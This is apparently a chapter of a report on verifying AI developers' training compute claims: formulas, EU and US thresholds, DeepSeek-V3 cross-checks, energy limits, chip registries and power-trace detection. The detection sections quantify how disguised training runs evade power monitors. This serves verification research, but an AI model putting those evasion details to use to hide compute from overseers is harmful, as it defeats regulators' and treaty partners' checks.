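# Checking AI developers' claims about training compute and data without relying on their word

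## What developers claim about training, and why it is hard to check

Companies that build large AI models make claims about how much computing power they used, which chips they used, and what text, images and code they trained the models on. These claims appear in technical reports, press releases and filings to regulators, and outsiders can seldom confirm them. AI verification is a young research field that looks for ways to check them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, in this case without exposing the AI system or its owner's trade secrets.

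### Training runs and how to count them

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. At the start of a training run they are more or less random. Software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one), compares the model's guess at each next token with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly so that the guess would have been better. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. A modern run usually lasts two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips. Later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, adjust the same weights for particular uses.

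The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. Working out how each weight should change takes about twice as much again, 4 FLOP. Over a whole run with N parameters and D tokens, that gives

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A longer calculation that includes the extra compute needed for very long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the formula's estimate is about 6% too low. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those parameters.

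The other way to count compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of top speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is typically 20% to 60% in language-model training. An H100 has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at an assumed 40% utilisation Meta's chips would have needed about 67 days.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It needs only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and leaves the weights unchanged. The same chips can do both training and inference, and training increasingly includes inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, software scores them, and the scores guide how the weights are updated, so a good part of the training is inference. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute for R1, a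 reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

This also means that two honest developers can report different totals for the same work, so anyone checking a figure must first settle what it measures. Suppose a company uses one model to write training text for another. Erben and colleagues would generally leave the compute used to write that text out of the second model's total, but a recital of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. If the company merges ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into one, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP if it adds them up and 10²⁵ if it takes the largest. Erben and colleagues recommend taking the largest, though they acknowledge that this rule could hide compute.

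### A quantity, a description, a negative

Developers' claims about training take different forms, and the form matters a great deal for checking them. Some claims state a quantity, such as "We used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP." Others describe what was used, such as "We used these documents and this code." Others deny that something happened, such as "We carried out no other large training run" or "no user data went into the model."

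When a developer claims a quantity, such as training compute, a verifier can ask for the inputs and redo the multiplication. A description of the training data is harder to check, because the listed documents may be real but have nothing to do with the model on sale. Someone also has to show that the model's weights came from training on those documents.

Logs cannot prove that a developer did not carry out a forbidden training run. Even if the developer hands over complete and honest logs for every chip it admits to having, the run may have taken place on chips it never mentioned. To rule that out, a verifier has to account for all the hardware on which such a run could happen, whoever owns it. Erben and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from checking declared figures, and a harder one for any single regulator, since about 75% of data centres lie outside Europe. A claim that no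 user data was used in training is similarly hard to check, because a verifier has to rule out user data, including reworded copies of it, across trillions of tokens.

The other two forms of claim can also contain negatives. A developer can prove that it used *at least* a certain number of FLOP by showing the work, but a regulator with a threshold wants to know that it used *at most* a certain number, which requires evidence that no further work was done anywhere else. Similarly, a bank statement can show that someone spent at least a certain sum, but not that they have no second account. A list of data sources, too, is often of interest mainly for what is missing from it.

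Some negative claims are manageable to check because their scope is limited, as with "these racks did no training this month" compared with "nobody trained anything." *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (Amodo, 2026) gives as one example the claim that a particular body of compute is doing inference and not training. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in such claims being checkable, but limiting a claim to particular compute does leave a finite amount to check.

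### Who relies on the claims

Customers want to know which model is answering them and whether the supplier keeps their data, as Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*. A supplier that falsely promises not to train on customers' files can win the contract and still train on them.

For regulators, the main danger is that developers will understate their compute. A developer that reports too little can escape the duties attached to large models, and one that never declares the model escapes all of them. Investors create less predictable incentives. A low training cost makes a company look efficient, while a huge cluster makes it look ahead of its rivals, so the same company could have reason to understate its compute to one audience and overstate it to another. Developers might also benefit from overstating compute to regulators. If the legal threshold followed the largest known training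 run, an option Erben and colleagues discuss, leading laboratories could time or shape their disclosures to move it.

The stakes are higher between rival states. If two governments agree to limit training, one that trains in secret can gain the lead that the agreement was meant to prevent. And if a government keeps to the agreement but cannot show that it does, the other may assume it is cheating and act on that assumption.

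### Compute thresholds in law

One of these claims, the amount of compute used in training, already has legal consequences. Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high-impact capabilities", and so as a possible systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025).

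The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A 2026 amendment delayed the dates for high-risk AI systems but appears to have left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because the lower threshold catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

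The American states chose the higher threshold from the start. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), enacted on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and counting rule, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that Pozza, Scott and White (2026) describe. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law whose definitions are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties start only in 2028.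 Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was almost four times the European threshold and well under half the American one.

In Europe, providers must document their compute, training time and energy use, and hand over the documents on request. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that the annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines covers both ways of counting compute and allows estimates to be out by up to 30%. That margin is sensible for honest bookkeeping, but it would also let a developer report a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 0.9 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵.

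California and New York require less, and neither makes developers publish their training compute. Both forbid materially false statements, but only about catastrophic risk and the developer's own safety framework, and both allow redactions to protect trade secrets. In practice, the developer calculates the figure that determines whether the law applies to it. The California legislature evidently saw this problem, because its law requires a yearly review of the definitions, the first by 1 January 2027, with the aim of making them "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

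### Provers, verifiers and commitments

Researchers in this field borrow their vocabulary from cryptography. The *prover* is the party making the claim, usually the developer or the owner of the chips. The *verifier* is the party checking it, such as a regulator, an auditor, a customer or a rival state.

How strong a check must be depends on the prover. A *covert adversary* will cheat only if it expects not to be caught, so even a fairly weak check can deter it. If each inspection independently has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a fraud, twenty inspections will expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That risk may well deter a company with a reputation and a share price to protect, but it might not deter a government that believes its survival is at stake.

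The most useful small tool is the *commitment*, which can be made with a hash function. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common one, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Suppose a developer finishes a list of its training documents in March. It adds a long random string, so that nobody can discover the contents by hashing guesses, and publishes only a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the result. In September a regulator asks for the list, and the developer hands it over with the random string. The regulator computes the fingerprint, and if it matches the one published in March, the list is unchanged. The developer could keep the list secret for those six months, but could not rewrite it after hearing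 what the regulator was looking for.

A commitment keeps the prover from changing the file unnoticed, but a list that was false in March is still false in September. Commitments are useful because they force the prover to choose its story before it knows which parts the verifier will test.

### Evidence that gives too much away

The obvious way to check a training run is to repeat all or part of it, but this requires the same code, data and starting weights, which developers guard most closely. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for its training. The code contains the methods that give a company an advantage over its competitors, and the data may include customers' files. Even the inputs to the 6 × N × D formula are sensitive. Erben and colleagues note that developers may treat model architecture and dataset size as proprietary, and these researchers prefer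 the hardware-based count for regulatory use partly because it reveals less.

States have similar worries on a larger scale. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and finds it sharpest where basic facts, such as a data centre's location or computing capacity, might reveal something of strategic value. The verifier can have secrets too. Harack gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may itself contain such knowledge, and adds that a prover who sees the test in advance can prepare a model to pass it.

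Technical methods can partly resolve this conflict. In a demonstration that Harack describes, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed that several organisations can inspect a piece of code together and then run it on their private data, revealing only the result. Chips that isolate a computation from the machine's owner protected the data. Harack thinks this protection is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against the United States or China. It therefore eases the conflict between a regulator and a company, but the problem remains largely unsolved for the two states that would most need a solution.

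### From the 2020 report to the July 2026 call

The field began fairly clearly in April 2020, when Miles Brundage and colleagues from OpenAI, Google Research and several universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The paper proposed institutional, software and hardware mechanisms to help AI developers make claims that outsiders could check. Much of the expertise already existed in computer security and cryptography but had not been applied to AI.

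More specific designs followed. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips log their own activity for inspectors to examine. Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that the technology for this was still not ready. Other researchers studied cloud companies as a source of evidence, or nuclear arms control as a model for verification. By 2026 Amodo was building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA chips, and the startup Lucid Computing was operating a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

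On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried that AI would design its own successors faster than people can follow, and they said that the means to slow down together do not exist. Experts told Nolan that verification matters because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, so each would want proof that the others had slowed too.

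Five weeks later, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws went further. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the laboratories to immediately set up a pacing agreement that third parties could verify independently, but did not specify how.

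## Checking published figures against each other and against energy and water use

The easiest check on a compute claim uses only the developer's published figures. Training compute can be calculated from the model and its data or from the hardware. These methods use different inputs, so if their results differ greatly, at least one published figure is wrong. Energy use provides another check, because chips cannot compute without drawing power, and water use provides a much weaker one.

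### How outsiders estimate training compute

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems and estimates training compute where developers do not report it. It prefers to count operations from the model's architecture and data, because estimating from hardware usually requires a guess at utilisation. Its guide to these methods, *Estimation*, puts typical utilisation at 30% to 50% for large distributed runs.

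When a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the trend to estimate how much compute the developer's model probably needed to reach its score. This is a poor check on honesty, because a developer that finds a more efficient way to train will appear to have used more compute than it did.

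Epoch gives each estimate one of three 90% confidence ranges. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the true value, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. An estimate can still be Confident if utilisation is the only input Epoch had to guess. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is Speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. The top of a Speculative range is almost a thousand times the bottom, far too wide to show whether a model passed a legal threshold. Epoch also rates figures that come directly from developers as Confident. That makes sense for a historical database, but a verifier cannot take those figures on trust.

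### DeepSeek-V3, worked through

DeepSeek-V3 makes a good example because DeepSeek published nearly all the inputs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count, so the first method gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

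or about a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

The same report gives 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. That is about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as the H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers. The implied utilisation is about 33%, which is plausible.

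This result changes a little with the assumptions. The 14.8 trillion tokens were processed in the main stage of training, which took 2.664 million of the hours, and counting only those hours raises utilisation to 35%. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit number format that the chips process faster. Utilisation is 22% when measured against the FP8 top speed that Denain and Wu use, 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is low but possible.

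Mistakes stand out much more clearly. If someone enters all 671 billion parameters, the total is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would require every chip to run at six times its top speed. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on grading AI research tools, includes a real error in the other direction, a claim that V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours, which is a thousand times too many. With that figure, the chips would have run at 0.03% of top speed. The paper's automated fact-checker flagged the error but wrongly reported that DeepSeek had not published the $5.6 million cost.

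V3's reported 2.8 million GPU-hours surprised many people. Willison pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.84 million, about 11 times as many, for a similar number of tokens. But Llama also uses about 11 times as many parameters for each token (all 405 billion, against V3's 37 billion). The reported figures therefore imply nearly the same utilisation for both runs, and most of V3's saving came from using fewer parameters per token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) recalculates V3's training compute from its architecture and a rule of thumb for the amount of training data. It arrives at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million.

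Published figures can agree with each other and still all be false. Anyone can count V3's parameters, because DeepSeek published the weights, but outsiders have to take the company's word for the token count and the GPU-hours. If utilisation could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the reported hours fit any total from 2 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cross-check is good at catching honest mistakes and careless lies, but a developer that wanted to mislead could pass it by choosing false numbers that match.

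### What the "$5.6 million" left out

DeepSeek multiplied its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. It said plainly that this covered only the official training run and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see how much it contributes.)

In January 2025 the $5.6 million figure became famous as the cost of the whole model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, called that wrong. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history, and that it shared about 50,000 NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. They put the total capital cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI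 models* also objected to the number, but an added note acknowledged that the public reaction was mostly at fault, since DeepSeek had stated what the figure excluded. The two sides were measuring different things, since one run on 2,048 chips can cost $5.6 million in notional rent even if the company has access to 50,000 chips.

DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the outputs of a model from its R1 series, a technique called distillation, and the $5.6 million leaves out the cost of training that "teacher" model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use V3 to show how a narrow count can make a project look cheap. They propose seven principles for regulators:

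1. Count all the compute and money that the developer spent on the way to the final system, including data preparation, teacher models and discarded attempts.
2. Leave out whatever went into existing open resources that the developer got for free. A developer's own recent releases may still have to count, or it could publish a half-finished model and then exclude it.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material from the data, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it.
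4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exclusion.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which can trigger a duty. Human-written data costs a lot of money and almost no compute, while machine-written data does the reverse.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

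The first principle is the most contentious. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, leaves out teacher models, while the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines include them. The broader count is harder to manipulate but harder to check. A verifier can compare one run's tokens with its GPU-hours, but no simple formula predicts how many failed experiments a company should have run. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will be unclear, such as basic research that feeds into several models, and rely on the itemised report to reveal them.

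The excluded work can be most of the total. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and disclosed their spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu compared those disclosures with outside estimates of the companies' final training runs, which they converted from FLOP to dollars. Final runs accounted for about 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6% of $5 billion. These estimates are very uncertain, and one MiniMax video model could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. If DeepSeek's final run accounted for a similar share of spending, its $5.6 million cost would suggest roughly $25 million to $58 million of research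 compute in all.

The hardware method also depends on the type of chip, which was at issue in another 2026 case. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. It recovered traces of the weights' initial random values and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 matched NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the US restricts from export to China, while earlier ones matched the previous generation. This shows how the weights were first created and makes training on Blackwell likely, but does not prove it. One of the six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The first method therefore gives about 8 × 10²² FLOP per trillion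 training tokens, whatever the chip. But if the model was trained on Blackwell, using the older chip's speed in the hardware method would give a total that is much too low.

### From GPU-hours to energy

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other loads in the building, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip at peak. Chips rarely draw their rated maximum throughout a run, so 1 kilowatt is a reasonable round figure for the average. V3's training would then have used

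2.788 million GPU-hours × 1 kW ≈ 2.8 GWh

For DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, that is about 2 megawatts for 57 days. At the rated peak, the run would use 3.8 GWh. If the electricity meter had recorded only 1 GWh, the claimed GPU-hours would be hard to believe. A reading of 10 GWh would mean that the site was doing much more than the declared run.

Energy use sets an upper limit on compute because every operation uses some energy. An H800 that drew 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and building, and ran constantly at its 16-bit top speed would use about one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation. At that rate, 2.8 GWh is enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times V3's total. Better utilisation could not get more 16-bit work from the same chips at the same power. Energy use does not set a lower limit, because chips can waste electricity, so high electricity use does not prove that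 a large training run took place.

The limit depends on the hardware and the number format, and rises to 1.5 × 10²⁵ with the FP8 speed above. It also changes from year to year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* finds that the power needed for frontier training doubles annually while training compute grows about fourfold. Much of the difference comes from more efficient chips, lower-precision formats, and longer runs, which spread the same energy over more time.

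Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work a cheating operator could hide within a plausible energy total. On an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, mostly because of the number format. The values the chip multiplies made a further difference of almost a factor of two. A verifier with only a power meter has to allow for honest work at the high end of the range. If the declared work uses less energy per operation than that, the operator can use the leftover energy for hidden work.

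They write the hidden work as β, a fraction of what the machine could do in the same period in the declared number format. It cannot exceed the smaller of two limits, one for energy and one for time:

energy limit: h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b

time limit: (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The r terms are the highest and lowest energy per operation for declared work, and the lowest for hidden work. The term b allows for uncertainty about idle power, and γ is how much faster the chip handles the hidden work's number format. For 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work, the r terms are 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, b is about 0.26 and γ is 2. The gap is widest when h is 0.42, where both limits come to about 1.16, so meter readings cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's normal capacity.

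That is a worst case that a real machine may not be able to reach. In an actual test, a cheating run that drew the same total energy as an honest one hid work worth 41% of capacity. The verifier can lower the bound to 34% by re-running the declared work to measure the energy it actually uses, but only if the chip's clock speed is also known. No method for reading the clock speed independently is ready for use. Assuming that the hidden work resembles a real language model, and tightening the allowance for idle power, lowers the bound to 5.9%. At a site with 100,000 chips, that fraction would still leave room for the work of almost 6,000, though nobody has tested whether it holds at that scale.

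### Why water says less

Multiplying the energy by the litres that the site uses per kilowatt-hour gives an estimate of water use. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so a site that shed all its heat by evaporation would need about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Flushing out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind can raise the total to about 2 litres. A site with sealed cooling loops and dry fans uses almost no water. Water use also depends on climate, because many sites cool with outside air in winter and evaporate water only in hot weather.

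The 2.8 GWh used for V3 could therefore have required anywhere from almost no water to about 5.6 million litres. A high water bill suggests that a site gave off a lot of heat, provided that the water went to cooling. But a site can give off a lot of heat and still have a low water bill, so water use cannot set an upper limit on compute. Electricity and water bills also help only with sites that the verifier already knows about. Finding unknown sites by their power use or heat is a separate problem.

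### Telling training from inference by its power trace

A monthly energy total cannot show what the chips were doing. The same 2.8 GWh could have gone into training V3, answering users' questions or forecasting the weather. A moment-to-moment recording of power use can reveal more. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly compute together, exchange results and update the weights, often about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

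When nobody is hiding anything, researchers can reliably tell training from inference on a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the weights were updated.

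In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) instead used the chips' built-in sensors to measure power, temperature and other signals once a second. They identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine NVIDIA chip models. Collecting these readings adds almost no overhead, but they pass through software that the operator may control. A cloud company can use them to check its tenants, but a regulator checking the chips' owner would first need tamper-resistant hardware. An outside probe doesn't depend on the operator's software, but someone has to install and guard it.

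Disguised training is harder to catch. Both teams had the most trouble with training that changes only a small set of added weights and mixes those updates with inference. Without examples of this disguise to learn from, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43% of the training, and Gargiulo and Kulp's caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the power dip at each weight update raised Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate to at least 98%. The four disguises they tested also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

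A verifier can learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else, without having to anticipate every disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a small language model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including those with five kinds of disguise it had no examples of. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, it depends on clean recordings of the declared work. If the operator trains during those recordings, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

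These measurements all come from individual chips or small groups of them, and few operators would let an inspector put a probe on every chip in a data centre. A meter on the building's power supply is more realistic. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that took at least two readings a second, and searched the readings for the rhythm of training, allowing for drift. They detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day if each window counted separately.

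The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step and hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. But these detection rates come from simulated power draw, and no one has yet confirmed them at a real data centre. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the detector, and an energy store large enough to flatten the building's power draw would erase the signal.

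## Tracking AI chips from the factory to the data centre

Meter readings and power traces help only at sites the verifier already knows about, whereas chip tracking starts at the factories. A verifier that knows how many AI chips exist and where each one is can work out the most compute any developer could have used for training, and can notice when chips go missing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and because advances in distributed training may let many small sites work together as one large one.

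### Why AI chips can be counted

An AI chip such as the H100 combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model's weights and deliver them fast enough to keep the logic busy. NVIDIA designs the chip, but other companies make it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that there are few of them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins logic to memory, and no other company can match its scale and quality.

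A verifier could compare these companies' records with each other. An H100 uses five stacks of memory. Suppose a packaging plant receives 500,000 stacks and reports 80,000 finished chips. Those chips account for 400,000 stacks, so the plant has to show that it stored or scrapped the other 100,000. Otherwise they could have gone into 20,000 unreported chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to remain true for some years. But a count based only on ASML's and TSMC's records would miss some AI chips, because China's SMIC already makes them for Huawei without EUV machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period when so few companies control production is ending. Compute meters and similar controls built into chips would take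 18 months to 4 years to develop, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to spread. Ansari estimates that production may not stay this concentrated for much longer than that.

### One chip's life in a registry

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip trading.

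The chip begins as one of about 60 dies on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. Some dies have defects, so the registry's first entry would give the wafer's number and how many dies passed testing. It should also list the failures, because someone could write off a good die as faulty and sell it. After packaging, the chip would get its own entry, with a serial number and, if it holds a secret signing key, the matching public key so that others can check its signatures.

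A server maker then typically installs eight such chips in one machine. The registry would link the chips' numbers to the server's, so that anyone who later opens the server can tell whether someone has swapped the chips. When the server is sold, the registry would record the buyer, the buyer's real owners and the destination. Distributors may resell the server several times before it reaches a data centre, and each sale needs an entry.

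The entry made at installation is the most valuable, because the earlier paperwork shows only where the chip was supposed to go. Someone has to confirm that the chip arrived and record the building, rack and date. The verifier then needs to know that it has stayed there. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to check. Inspectors can count the chips and leave security cameras behind, which could start immediately but requires access to the data centre. Alternatively, the chips can report their own location. This is less intrusive, but the chips probably need better protection against tampering than they have now.

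When an owner resells a chip, both parties would report the sale and someone would confirm the chip's new location. Scrapping is easier to abuse because nobody expects to find a destroyed chip at the next inspection. If an operator with 100,000 chips reports 5% of them broken each year, 5,000 chips drop out of the count, so an inspector would want to see their remains.

### From a chip count to a limit on training

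With a reliable count, a verifier can use the hardware method of estimating compute to set an upper limit on what a developer could have trained. Suppose the registry shows that a developer had 5,000 H100s for 120 days, or about 1.04 × 10⁷ seconds. At a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 60% utilisation, the high end of the usual range, the limit is

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.6 × (1.04 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

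An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a careful verifier would double this to 6.2 × 10²⁵. The developer could have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but not the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. Using the same chips for a full year would raise the limit to about 1.9 × 10²⁶, so the registry needs to record dates as well as the number of chips.

This limit holds only if the developer had no other chips, and a list of the chips it owns cannot show that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so a verifier would also need cloud companies' rental records. Epoch also estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use, including rented chips. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, these estimates are based on power capacity, financial filings and analysts' figures, not on counting chips.

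The same arithmetic shows how many chips a cheating developer would need to hide. At a more typical 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP of 16-bit work in 120 days. About 2,400 hidden chips could therefore complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in that time, and about 24,000 could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

Without a registry, outsiders have to estimate who owns which chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes more than 70% of the world's AI computing power to five US companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google has the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the total. To convert other chips to this unit, Epoch AI divides their top 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

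Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. They describe these as chips, but the numbers appear to be H100-equivalents, since Google's 5 million make up a quarter of the total. The rest are 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million held by other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. The 24,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be 0.7% of that 3.36 million.

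Epoch AI's figures for the chips it attributes to particular owners are also uncertain, because it divides NVIDIA's sales among customers using analysts' estimates and the customers' spending on equipment, rather than tracking serial numbers. It estimates Google's own TPU chips at between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than China's entire attributed share. The estimate of NVIDIA's sales to China relies on the company's reported revenue there and does not explicitly include smuggled chips, so a server sold in Singapore and then taken to China may still be counted under "other" owners.

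These estimates are good enough to show which companies could train a frontier model, but not to show that nobody else did. A registry of new chips would not solve this straight away, because millions of chips would already have been sold before it started. Koopmanschap and Barten would ask owners to declare those chips when an agreement begins, and look for undeclared ones by other means, such as satellite images. If every new chip were registered from then on, the number of undeclared chips could at least stop growing.

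### How smuggled chips got past the checks

Since October 2022, the US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Ansari observes that these controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect when a buyer in a third country passes it on. The controls provide no way to do either.

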